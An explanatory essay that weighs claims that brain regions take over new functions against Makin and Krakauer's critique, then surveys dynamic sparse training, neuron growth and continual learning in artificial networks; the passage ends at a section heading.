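Eagleman also points to blind people, whose visual areas become active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Many of them have unusually keen touch and hearing. The change seems to start quickly. In Digital Trends, he says that after about an hour in a blindfold, touch and sound begin to cause small responses in visual areas. He takes this to mean that unused territory is open to "takeover". He also suggests that dreams evolved to defend the visual cortex at night by activating it about every 90 minutes.

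Sensory substitution delivers information from one sense through another. Eagleman's company sells a wristband that turns sound into patterns of vibration on the skin, and deaf wearers learn to notice when someone calls their name or a machine beeps. Eagleman concludes that sense organs are "plug and play", and that a brain will work out how to use any useful data it receives.

Textbooks also describe classic experiments on adult monkeys. After researchers amputated a monkey's middle finger, the patch of cortex that had responded to that finger seemed to start responding to the fingers on either side. In monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm, the patch that had responded to the hand now responded to touch on the chin.

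### Maps with one winner at each point

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept that people recover or develop remarkable abilities, but reject the usual explanation that brain regions take over new functions. They would call a region reorganised only if it received a new kind of input, performed a computation it could not perform before, and thereby guided behaviour in a new way. In their view, none of the famous studies convincingly meets all three conditions. They argue that apparent takeover is usually the strengthening of existing inputs and capacities.

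They object mainly to how researchers draw the maps in the finger experiments. The usual rule, "winner takes all", assigns each point in the cortex to the finger that produces the strongest response there. Suppose a point responds with strength 10 to the index finger, 6 to the middle finger and 3 to the thumb. The map labels it an index-finger point. If the animal loses its index finger, the same rule relabels it a middle-finger point, even though its response to the middle finger is still 6.

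Makin's group tested this in people in 2022. They mapped the fingers with a high-resolution scanner, numbed the index finger with a nerve block, and mapped the other four again. Responses to the neighbouring fingers seemed to have spread into the index finger's area. But the researchers got a statistically identical map from the scans taken before the block when they left the index finger out of the comparison.

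The method can therefore show a takeover where none occurred, but this may not fully explain the monkey results. When researchers cut the nerve that serves much of the palm, most of the change in the map appeared immediately, too soon for new connections to have grown. The new responses then kept sharpening for months, which Makin and Krakauer attribute to ordinary Hebbian tuning of existing inputs.

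The chin responses are harder to explain as a mapping error, because signals from the hand and the face reach the cortex by separate routes. Later experiments traced the change to the brainstem. Silencing the brainstem relay for the hand eliminated the chin responses, but silencing the cortex's face area did not. The hand area was therefore still receiving input through its usual relay. This is a good argument against reorganisation of the cortex, but a weaker one against Eagleman, whose claim requires only that some part of the brain changed its connections.

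### Recovery from stroke

Even a real change in a map may have little to do with recovery. Randolph Nudo's group trained squirrel monkeys to make fine finger movements, then caused a small stroke in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. With intensive practice, the monkeys regained their skill in three to four weeks. When the researchers stimulated the cortex near the damage, places that had moved the elbow and shoulder now moved the fingers and wrist.

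Recovery did not require an expanded finger map, even though the expansion looks like a clear case of healthy tissue taking over from its damaged neighbour. In an earlier experiment, the group left monkeys to recover without training. Those monkeys also regained their skill, in about two months, while the remaining finger territory next to the stroke shrank and elbow and shoulder territory apparently replaced it.

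In another experiment, two monkeys recovered much of their hand use after losing the whole hand area of the primary motor cortex. Inactivating the premotor areas brought the disability back, but inactivating the rest of the primary motor cortex did not. The premotor areas have maps of the hand in healthy monkeys too.

### Deaf cats with cochlear implants

Some white cats are deaf from birth. In 2010 Lomber and colleagues compared three deaf cats with three hearing ones on a battery of visual tests. The deaf cats were better only at locating things far out to the side and at detecting motion. The researchers then cooled small areas of auditory cortex, which switches them off temporarily. Cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating things, and cooling a different area removed their advantage in detecting motion. Cooling either area did not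 affect the hearing cats' vision.

In 2011 Meredith and colleagues found a larger effect in three cats deafened soon after birth. Cooling another auditory area on one side almost abolished the cats' ability to turn towards things they saw on the opposite side. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound, made no difference. Cooling a visual area abolished the ability in both deaf and hearing cats, so the auditory cortex had not replaced the visual cortex.

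Land and colleagues then gave adult cats cochlear implants, which stimulate the inner ear electrically. Some of the cats had been deaf from birth and others had normal hearing. The researchers recorded from the area that had supported the deaf cats' superior motion detection. Its auditory responses in deaf cats matched those in hearing cats, but they should have been poor if vision had taken the area over. Far fewer neurons there responded to light than to the implant, and some neurons in the area responded to light in hearing cats too.

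Makin and Krakauer conclude that the area had kept its original function and that deafness had merely amplified a minor input. The implant result supports them, but the cooling results seem to me to show that the amplification mattered, because deaf cats needed the area for a visual task that hearing cats could do without it. Whether this counts as a new function depends on how one describes the old one. The function changed if it was hearing, but not if it was working out where things are, which the area still did using information from another sense.

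### Three people before and after losing an arm

Studies of human amputees had generally compared them with other people, which cannot show whether an individual's body map has changed. For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned people before and after they lost an arm. Recruitment took seven years. Of 18 candidates, six could be tested before surgery and three completed the study. The researchers scanned these three twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. One returned for another scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans over a similar period.

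In the scanner, the participants moved one finger at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After surgery they moved the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still vividly feel. These were more than imagined movements, because the stump muscles contracted during them and the brain responded differently when the participants only imagined moving.

The maps hardly changed after surgery. At six months, the pattern of activity for each phantom finger closely resembled the pattern for the real finger (correlations of 0.68 to 0.91), and the match was as good as in the comparison group. A program trained on scans taken before surgery to tell the fingers apart could also tell the phantom fingers apart. At the three participants' final scans, it was right 90%, 67% and 89% of the time, better than chance for each. The lowest score came from the participant followed for five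 years, who already had trouble moving the fingers before the operation.

Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand area either. Lip activity there was no higher in 26 people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier, so a slow spread over decades also looks unlikely. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) had already reported finger maps that persisted decades after amputation.

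In two of the three participants, the patterns for different fingers were slightly less distinct at the last scan than before surgery, which Schone and colleagues think may be due to the long gap between scans. They also found no sign that existing inputs from the lips had grown stronger. This goes further than the 2023 argument, which explained the monkey results by such strengthening, although Makin co-wrote both papers.

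In *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025), Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University, defends a version of reorganisation. He objects that the monkey researchers mapped responses to touch, whereas these maps came from movement, which the brain initiates. Makin answers that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so an expanded lip area should have shown up. This is reasonable, but only a test with touch alone would settle the point. Godde also suspects that the participants' diseased arms had changed their maps before the first scan, but this is less likely because their hand activity looked normal then.

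His remaining objection is about terminology. He agrees that losing an input unmasks existing connections, but he calls this functional reorganisation because neurons then respond differently. Krakauer replies that the original claim was about regions taking over new functions. The new evidence against that narrower claim is strong for adults, even with only three participants. It may not extend to children, since Schone and colleagues acknowledge a report of remapping in young amputees.

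The older view also persists in medicine. *Clinical manifestation of regional abnormal cortical plasticity* (2026) still treats the reorganisation of body maps as well established in phantom limb pain. If this reorganisation does not occur, therapies designed to reverse it have the wrong target.

### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

The best evidence that a brain region can take on a new function comes from newborn animals. In experiments published in 2000, researchers operated on ferrets on their first day of life so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, the relay that normally sends sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light. Patches of it responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, an arrangement typical of the visual cortex. The sideways connections within it had also come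 to resemble those of the visual cortex, although the researchers had not operated on the cortex itself.

The researchers then tested whether the ferrets could use this input. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond one way to light and another to sound. When they destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, the ferrets still recognised light as light. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well, the ferrets largely lost this ability.

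Makin and Krakauer call the work seminal and accept that the input and the physiological responses were new. They object that detecting a light is a simple task that does not require the new map of angles. The auditory and visual cortex also share a basic layout, so the auditory cortex may have applied its usual operations to visual input. The original researchers suggested something similar.

All this is plausible, but it hardly supports Makin and Krakauer's conclusion that the cortex can never take on a new function, even early in development. The task could not test whether the ferrets used the new map, so the results don't show that the map was useless. And if different areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, that is close to what Eagleman means by "plug and play".

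Researchers had to reroute nerve fibres in the ferrets, but in opossums, removing the eyes was enough to make the visual cortex take on new functions. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* describes an experiment in which Kahn and Krubitzer removed both eyes from four-day-old opossum pups. When the animals were adults, neurons in what would have been the primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both.

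### Language in the visual cortex

Much of the evidence from blind people fits the idea that brain regions keep their function and only the sense that supplies their input changes. An area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to body shapes felt by hand in blind people. After long training, it also responds to body shapes conveyed by a sensory-substitution device. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate an area associated with reading printed words. Sensory substitution can therefore work without any region taking on a new function.

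Blindfolding provides even weaker evidence. New synapses generally take hours or days to form fully, so small responses after one hour of blindfolding are much more likely to come from existing connections that vision normally masks.

Language and mathematics are harder to explain this way. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond more strongly to sentences with complicated grammar and to harder sums, though neither task has much to do with seeing. Marina Bedny argued in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) that the young cortex can take on a wide range of unrelated functions, and Saccone, Tian and Bedny defended the same view in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (2024).

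Makin and Krakauer reply that results from these complex tasks could have other explanations, and that no one has shown that the primary visual cortex performs such computations. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept Makin and Krakauer's three conditions as a reasonable strict test, but they do not think that unmasking an old input is enough to explain responses that vary with grammar and difficulty. They also cite a finding that people with stronger responses in these areas do better on grammatical tasks. This is the best current reply to Makin and Krakauer, though a correlation does not show that the visual cortex helps process grammar. Mengyu Tian co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 defence of Bedny's view.

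*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compares brain activity at rest in 30 blind adults, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants. The links between the infants' secondary visual areas and the rest of the brain resembled those of blind adults more than those of sighted adults. The links that blind adults use may therefore be present from the start, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But these areas also seem to need years of seeing to develop their usual adult connections, which fits Bedny's view that experience helps determine what they do.

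Even if Bedny is right, this flexibility looks quite unlike that of a system with no final state. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity*, such large-scale change occurs only in people who lack a sense from birth, although Xiao and colleagues cite some specific changes in people who went blind later. Over two years, *Stable individual plasticity patterns in blindness* followed eight people born blind. The connections of their primary visual cortex, measured by correlated activity, differed from person to person but were stable enough for a program to tell the participants apart at every scan.

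### Children after hemispherectomy

Eagleman is right that many children do surprisingly well with one working hemisphere. Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy*, reviewed 455 children at five epilepsy centres, about five years after surgery on average. (In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect the hemisphere and leave most of it in place.)

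| Outcome at last follow-up | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Able to walk unaided | 77% |
| Free of seizures | 75% |
| Able to speak | 68% |
| Able to grasp at will with the affected hand | 8% |

Almost a quarter of the patients could not walk unaided, about a third could not speak, and very few could grasp with the hand opposite the disconnected hemisphere. Describing the outcome as a slight limp therefore understates the impairments.

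Granovetter, Cline and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Outcomes of Pediatric Hemispheric Surgery*, asked the guardians of 200 patients about diagnoses before and after surgery. Half of the patients were four or younger at the time of the operation, well within Eagleman's limit. Afterwards, 94% had a new diagnosis affecting vision, 86% movement and 73% cognition. Even so, 86% were free of seizures, and 99% of guardians said the patient's quality of life had improved. The operation was evidently worth it for most families, but the children were not "fine" if that means the missing half of the brain made no difference.

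Surgery did not cause all of these disabilities, since the children already had serious brain disease. *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* reports no significant change in walking, grasping or speech among 16 patients, though a moderate change could go undetected in so small a group. The healthy hemisphere may also have been compensating for years before the operation, which would make recovery look faster than it was.

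The pattern of recovery also suggests how recovery happens. Language usually depends more on the left hemisphere, but matching areas on the right are also active during language tasks in healthy people. When a child loses the left hemisphere, these areas can take on more of a function they already share. The remaining hemisphere is much less able to replace fine control of the hand opposite the lost hemisphere. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* reports that the loss of half the visual field is also lasting.

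Children born without a hemisphere give Eagleman a better example. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* cites a person whose single hemisphere had developed maps of both halves of the visual field. While this person's brain was still forming, the nerve fibres from the eyes could connect to a different part of it, which they cannot easily do after a surgeon disconnects their usual destination.

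### Why synapse turnover does not imply takeover

All of this is consistent with the steady replacement of synapses in adult brains, which happens on a much smaller scale. A new spine can connect only with an axon that already passes nearby, so the axons present limit what a neuron can come to respond to.

Suppose a neuron in the touch cortex has 100 synapses, and four-fifths of the axons within its reach carry signals from the index finger and one-fifth from the middle finger. If synapses form and disappear at random, the neuron could replace all 100 and still have about 80 from the index finger and 20 from the middle finger, so the finger map would stay the same. The neuron's response can also change without new connections. If the index finger stops sending signals and the 20 middle-finger synapses double in strength, the neuron's response to the middle finger doubles.

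Learning can shift these proportions by helping some synapses survive. But a neuron with no route from the ear cannot start responding to sound just by growing new spines to connect with nearby axons. Axons would have to grow in from elsewhere, or neurons earlier in its input pathway would have to change the signals they pass on. Makin and Krakauer say that an area's long-range connections and internal properties together form a "connectional fingerprint" that largely determines what it can do. In monkeys that had lost feeling in an arm, researchers found no measurable increase in axons crossing between the hand and face areas of the cortex.

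Zeiger and colleagues (2021) studied the mouse barrel cortex, the same area where Trachtenberg and colleagues saw so many spines come and go. They used a small stroke to destroy the patch devoted to one whisker, then checked whether neurons in the surrounding patches began responding to that whisker in place of the lost neurons. When they plucked all the other whiskers, so that the mice had to rely on this one, surrounding neurons that already responded to it began to respond more strongly. But they found no sign that the brain had recruited additional neurons to replace the ones it had lost.

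## Artificial networks that add and remove their own connections

A neuron can connect only with axons that already pass nearby, whereas a program can connect any unit in one layer to any unit in the next. But every connection requires memory and arithmetic. Dynamic sparse training, the closest machine counterpart of structural plasticity, uses a sparse network, in which most of the possible connections are missing. The program fixes the number of connections in advance and changes which ones exist as the network learns.

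### A mask over the weights

The weights between two layers form a table W, with one entry for each possible connection. A second table of the same shape, the mask M, holds a 1 where a connection exists and a 0 where it doesn't. The network works with

W ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies each weight by the mask entry in the same position. Ordinary training changes the numbers in W, and rewiring changes M.

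Two layers of 1,000 units have a million possible connections between them. At a density of 5%, the mask keeps 50,000 of these, and each unit receives 50 inputs on average. The formula that gave 3.6 bits per synapse for the cortex gives 5.7 bits per connection here, so the choice of connections could in principle hold a lot of information.

### Random regrowth

In July 2017 Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, introduced sparse evolutionary training, or SET. It works as follows:

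1. The program places connections at random. Their number is a constant times the total number of units in the two layers. With a constant of 20, which Mocanu and colleagues used for classifying images, two layers of 1,000 units get 40,000 connections, a density of 4%.
2. It trains the weights for one pass through the data.
3. It deletes the 30% of connections with weights closest to zero, here 12,000.
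4. It adds 12,000 new connections at random and returns to step 2.

After the last deletion the program adds nothing, and the wiring stays as it is.

On a standard set of small photographs, a SET network with about 0.3 million weights classified 74.8% correctly. A conventional network of the same general type had reached 74.1% with 31 million weights, though the best conventional network of that type had reached 78.6%. *Sparse evolutionary Deep Learning with over one million artificial neurons* (2019) describes the use of SET to train networks of more than a million units on ordinary computers.

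SET also shows that random growth can produce orderly wiring. When Mocanu and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, connections accumulated on the middle pixels, where the digits are, and the edge pixels ended up with few or none. New connections formed everywhere, but the useful ones survived more often. The mouse experiments on motor learning suggest a similar process in the brain.

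A few months later Bellec, Kappel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Rewiring*, presented DEEP R, which they based partly on imaging of synapse turnover. It gives every possible connection a permanent sign, positive or negative, and every existing connection a strength θ. At each training step,

change in θ = −η × gradient − η × α + noise

where η is the learning rate. The gradient term reduces the network's error, α pulls every strength towards zero, and the noise is a small random push. If θ falls below zero, the connection goes dormant, and the program wakes a randomly chosen dormant connection at strength zero.

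If a connection has strength θ = 0.004 and a gradient of 0.05, with η = 0.1, α = 0.01 and no noise, its strength changes by −0.005 − 0.001 = −0.006. This takes θ to −0.002, so the connection goes dormant. Ordinary training would have kept the connection and let its weight change sign.

With 1% of the possible connections, a DEEP R network recognised 96.3% of handwritten digits, less than two percentage points below the fully connected version. Pruning methods, which train a dense network and then cut connections, failed completely on both digits and speech sounds when very few connections remained. But with about 10% of the possible connections, a network with fixed random wiring also did surprisingly well on the digits. Bellec and colleagues suggest that the images contain a lot of redundant information, which would make them a weak test of rewiring.

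### Choosing connections by gradient

Random growth becomes inefficient when there are 950,000 empty places to try. RigL, which Evci and colleagues published in 2020, deletes the smallest weights as SET does, but adds the connections that would have the largest gradients. In their main experiments, it did this every 100 training steps, replacing up to 30% of the connections at first and a steadily smaller share later.

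Over about 250 updates, this is enough to replace the whole network 37 times. Some connections may still not change, because strong ones can survive every update and a deleted one can return immediately if its gradient is large.

Evci and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the accuracy of networks that kept 20% or 10% of their connections. It also gives the amount of arithmetic needed to train the 10% version, as a share of the amount needed to train the dense network.

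| Method | Accuracy at 20% | Accuracy at 10% | Training arithmetic at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random wiring | 70.6% | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Smaller dense network with as many weights | 72.1% | 68.9% | 0.12 |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% | 0.10 |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Pruning during training | 75.6% | 73.9% | 0.51 |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6% | 75.7% | 0.52 |

The full dense network reached 76.8% accuracy. Comparing RigL with fixed wiring gives the cleanest evidence that rewiring helps, because the two networks had the same number of connections and used about the same amount of computation. At 10% density, RigL added 6.2 percentage points over fixed wiring. SET, which regrows connections at random, added 3.8 points, more than half of RigL's gain.

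RigL did less well on text. At predicting the next character, it beat the other rewiring methods but not pruning. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) reports that pruning also gave better results than rewiring on GPT-2 small, an early language model, though pruning required much more computation because it starts from a dense network.

### Language models

When researchers tried these methods on larger language models, the error jumped after each round of rewiring. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, traced the jumps to the new connections and found that deleting connections without replacing them caused no jump.

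The problem comes from Adam, a common method for setting the size of each weight's steps. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of those gradients' squares. To set the step, it divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. A long-trained weight usually gets gradients of both signs. These partly cancel in the first average, so the weight's steps are smaller than the learning rate.

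A new connection starts with both averages at zero. With Adam's usual settings, its first gradient g makes them 0.1g and 0.001g², and the first step is

learning rate × 0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.16 × learning rate

if g is positive. The size of g cancels out, so even a connection with a tiny gradient takes a step about three times the learning rate. Adam has a correction for this at the start of training, but it has worn off by the time new connections appear.

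Xiao and colleagues restart the correction for each new connection and raise its learning rate gradually from zero, which largely removes the jumps. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), a paper on compressing trained language models, uses a similar warm-up for newly selected weights. These results suggest that Schumacher's growth rule, in which new connections learn fastest, could cause similar jumps.

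Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report the largest savings in training computation in *When Data Is Scarce*. They carried out 500 training runs, varying the amount of text, the number of passes through it and the density of the network. The sparse models rewired themselves by SET's rule. At the most efficient densities, they needed about an eighth to a tenth of the training computation to match dense models. For a fixed amount of text, a density of about 50% gave the lowest error.

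Sparse models also got more out of reading the same text repeatedly. Wu and colleagues estimate the value of repeated text as

effective text = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats, and R* measures how slowly repeats lose their value. They found R* to be 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% density. On this formula, 16 passes through a text are worth about 5.3 passes' worth of fresh text to a dense model and 7.1 to a sparse one.

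These results do not show how much of the benefit comes from rewiring, because the sparse models in the fitted runs were also rewired. The models were also small for 2026. The researchers fitted their formula to models with up to 1.92 billion possible weights and checked its predictions on models with up to 7.68 billion.

In very sparse networks, many units can also end up with no input. If a program places 1,000 connections at random between two layers of 1,000 units, a density of 0.1%, about 37% of the receiving units get none, so their outgoing connections carry no information about the data. Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, found that at densities of 1% or less, the standard rules tend to destroy the paths from input to output. They propose deleting connections that are not on a complete path before any others, and favouring new connections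 that would be on one.

### Adding whole units

Other methods add units as well as connections. Adult brains do much less of this, although new neurons appear in the dentate gyrus of adult rodents. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) asks whether a trained network can make good use of units that are added late.

Lillo and Cheney trained image classifiers on photographs in 100 classes. One network started with 5% of the units in its final layers and added more in stages, while another started with all of them and removed some. When both had half of the units, the growing network classified 54.3% of images correctly, compared with 50.2% for the shrinking one and 49.7% for a dense network that kept all its units. But the difference between the growing and shrinking networks disappeared when Lillo and Cheney kept the final selections of units and retrained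 both from the start, so the growing network's advantage had not come from a better set of units.

The new units were about as active as the old ones, or more so, from the moment they joined, but their gradients were much weaker and stayed weaker through each stage. This can happen because a unit's activity depends on its incoming connections, while its training signal comes back through its outgoing ones. For example, if the next layer has an error signal of 0.2, an established outgoing weight of 0.5 passes back 0.1, but a new weight of 0.05 passes back only 0.01, so an equally active new unit can learn a tenth as fast.

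That is one plausible cause, but Lillo and Cheney do not commit to a single explanation. They had chosen units that would be active once switched on, which explains part of the activity. The weak gradients persisted when they chose units by gradient instead. They also describe growth as performing worse than pruning while the structure is changing, which is hard to reconcile with their figures of 54.3% and 50.2%.

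New units learn too slowly here, while new connections moved too fast in the language models, probably because the training methods differed. Lillo and Cheney used plain gradient descent in this experiment, so a weak gradient meant a small step. The language models were trained with Adam, which cancels the size of the gradient.

The location of the new units also affected how well a network relearned. In a deeper network, Lillo and Cheney shuffled the class labels after training and gave the network 2,400 steps to learn the new ones. The network grown only in its final layers learned faster at first, reaching about 25% accuracy after 500 steps compared with 19% for the dense network, but both finished near 51%. The network grown throughout finished at 41.9%, below the pruned network's 46.2%.

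Lillo and Cheney tried several remedies. Copying an existing unit in a way that kept the network's output unchanged did little good, and temporarily speeding up learning in new units was also among the less effective options. The best remedy was to replace the function f in every unit with one that still passes back some gradient when the unit's total input is negative. This brought the new units' gradients much closer to those of the old ones, and the networks later adapted better to new labels, but their accuracy on the original task fell. The replacement function also helped networks that did not grow. Pruning was still generally more reliable when tasks changed quickly.

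### What rewiring adds to weight change

Rewiring can help a small network find a good solution, but it cannot give the network an ability that the dense version lacks. A dense network can reproduce any sparse one by setting the unwanted weights to zero.

Evci and colleagues compared a network trained with fixed sparse wiring to a better one produced by pruning. They looked for a way to change the worse network's weights gradually into the better one's without a large rise in error along the way. They found no such path, straight or curved, using only the two sparse networks' connections. When they allowed all the connections of the dense network, they found a path along which the error fell almost steadily.

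When training resumed from the worse solution, the network stayed stuck with fixed wiring, but rewiring it with RigL let it escape. Changing weights alone can therefore be enough to escape if every connection is available. Rewiring lets a network with few connections reach solutions that it would otherwise need many more connections to reach.

Having fewer connections may itself be beneficial. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied small networks that memorise their training examples long before they learn the underlying rule. Of seven mechanisms borrowed from the brain, homeostasis helped them learn the rule the most, followed by removing connections. This supports making networks sparse, but it doesn't show that connections need to keep changing.

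The case for rewiring depends on connections being scarce, as they are in the brain and on many neuromorphic chips, which have circuits modelled on neurons. Connections are less scarce in a data centre, but fetching their weights from memory still uses a lot of energy. Bellec and colleagues cite one speech-recognition system in which fetching them took more than a hundred times as much energy as the arithmetic.

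### The cost of changing connections

Most software for dynamic sparse training stores the full weight matrix W, so it saves neither memory nor time. Chips that train neural networks are fastest at multiplying full matrices, and Xiao and colleagues note that these chips offer little support for scattered individual connections.

One compromise is a regular pattern that the hardware can exploit, such as keeping two weights in every group of four. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) reports that this kind of sparsity slightly reduced accuracy in language models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Mixing in dense training steps restored the lost accuracy, but the best mixture for the larger model had 3.5 dense steps for every sparse one. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) instead presents software for running truly sparse networks on graphics processors, while *BARTER* (2026) adapts dynamic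 sparse training to the standard dense routines.

*A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (Knight, Senk and Nowotny, 2025) describes a program that stores only the connections that exist in a network. The network's units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Each sending unit has a list of the units it connects to, with some empty slots at the end. A new connection goes into the first empty slot. When the program deletes a connection, it moves the last one on the list into the gap, so it doesn't have to rebuild the list.

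They used DEEP R to train a network of this kind to recognise hand gestures. With about 60,000 weights, it reached 88.9% accuracy, the same accuracy as a dense network with 5.5 million. Networks with 1% of the connections trained up to 15 times faster than dense ones. They reduced memory use about elevenfold, rather than a hundredfold, because of the empty slots.

Rewiring improved most of the sparse networks tested, but the gesture network with 60,000 weights was one of two exceptions. It did not do significantly better than a version with fixed random wiring. Its small size is therefore good evidence that sparsity is useful, but gives little support to rewiring.

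Changing connections took at most 0.5% of the training time in these gesture networks. In the group's other model, which simulates how a map forms in the brain, rewiring took about 90% of the running time at the largest size, 12,544 neurons. The gesture networks rewired once every 18,456 time steps, after processing 512 examples in parallel, whereas the map model rewired every 10 steps. The map model also had to rebuild a second index, which lists connections by receiving neuron, after each update. Knight and colleagues point out that only about half of these updates changed anything, so skipping the rest would save time.

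The choice of rule also affects how much computation rewiring takes. RigL needs gradients for connections that do not exist. Evci and colleagues keep the computation manageable on ordinary hardware by calculating those gradients only once every 100 steps, but Knight and colleagues consider calculating them impossible in a system that stores only existing connections. The small chips that would benefit most from rewiring may therefore be unable to use one of the most accurate methods for it.

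Brain simulators face the same difficulty, because most set up all the connections before a run starts. Fauth and colleagues report that the simulator Brian 2 can switch a synapse on or off during a run but cannot add or remove one. Some neuromorphic chips can rewire as they run. On BrainScaleS-2, analogue circuits act as neurons and synapses, and a small digital processor on the same chip changes the connections. Both generations of another system, SpiNNaker, have run networks that rewire.

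### Rewiring after training

Most of these networks stop rewiring before anyone uses them, whereas a mouse's cortex keeps changing throughout life. SET freezes the wiring when training ends. RigL stops rewiring about three-quarters of the way through training, because Evci and colleagues found that this gave slightly better accuracy. In Knight and colleagues' gesture networks, the wiring changed drastically during the first 100 batches of examples and hardly at all by the end.

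If the noise stays constant, DEEP R keeps replacing connections at a steady rate after accuracy has levelled off. Bellec and colleagues tested whether this helps when the task changes by reassigning the ten digits to different output units after every pass through the data. The network recovered each time, and its accuracy rose over successive reassignments. Its early layers changed least, which suggests that it kept general features of the digits and relearned only how to label them. Weight changes alone might allow the same reuse, so the experiment does not show that continued rewiring was necessary.

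This is continued training, because DEEP R still needs the right answer for each example to calculate its gradients. Knight and colleagues' map model learns without right answers. Two sheets of simulated neurons start with a rough map between them, and patches of input appear at random places on the first sheet. New connections are more likely to form between neurons in nearby positions, regardless of their activity. Connections between neurons that fire together strengthen, and weak connections are more likely to disappear. The map sharpens as long-distance connections disappear. After an initial period, connections form and disappear at similar rates until the end of the run.

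Of these systems, this one is the most similar to Eagleman's liveware because it has no separate training phase and its connections keep changing after the map has formed. But the run covers only 60 seconds of simulated time, and the network learns only which positions on the two sheets correspond.

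## Artificial networks that keep learning after training

Engineers could also keep the same connections in an ordinary network and continue training its weights while people use it, but they rarely do. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that this is because the new data usually have either too much effect or too little. Engineers commonly discard the old network instead and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

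Continual learning, or learning from a stream of new data with no end to training, faces two separate problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that Schumacher hoped to avoid. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new.

### Forgetting one task while learning another

Two weights are enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose a network's output is

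y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Task B is to output 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Weights of 0 and 2 solve both tasks.

If both weights start at 0 and the network trains only on task A, they rise together to 1 because their inputs are equal. Training then switches to task B. The second input is now 0, so the second weight has no gradient and stays at 1, while the first falls to 0. The network has learned task B, but on task A it now outputs 1 when it should output 2. Training on task B could not prevent this error because it included no examples of task A.

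One remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how much each weight mattered to the old task and penalises changes to it accordingly. In the two-weight example, both weights mattered equally to task A. If the penalty counts as much as the error on task B, the first weight settles at 0.5, and the network is wrong by 0.5 on each task. EWC treats each weight separately, so it misses the better solution of raising the second weight to make up for the fall in the first.

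Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training. In the example, training again on task A raises both weights by 0.5, and training again on task B returns the first to 0, which leaves the weights at 0 and 1.5. Each further round of both tasks halves the remaining error, so the weights approach 0 and 2. The drawback is having to keep the old data and spend computing time training on them again.

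Engineers can also make some parts of a network change more slowly than others, for instance by keeping a second copy of the weights that moves a little way towards the first at each step. Suppose the fast copy's weights have already switched to 0 and 1, and the slow copy moves 1% of the remaining distance at each step. After 10 steps the slow copy still outputs 1.90 on task A, but after 500 it outputs about 1.01. A slow copy on its own therefore only delays forgetting.

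*NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on long series of tasks. In one series, each task scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. Another used photographs from the Tiny ImageNet collection. The table also includes HAT, a stricter form of protection that reserves certain units for each task.

| Method | Digits: old tasks | Digits: recent tasks | Photographs: old tasks | Photographs: recent tasks |
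|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 46% | 62% | 8% | 92% |
| HAT | 22% | 26% | 52% | 79% |
| Replay of 4,000 stored examples | 63% | 68% | 32% | 92% |

The figures for old tasks show accuracy at the end of training, and those for recent tasks show average performance over the last quarter of the series. On the photographs, EWC learned new tasks well and forgot most of the old ones, while HAT remembered more but learned less. Replay did best on the digits and balanced learning and remembering reasonably well on the photographs.

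Brains appear to use something like all three remedies. Large spines outlast small ones, patterns of activity recur during sleep, and, according to an influential theory, the hippocampus learns quickly while the cortex learns slowly.

### Losing the ability to learn

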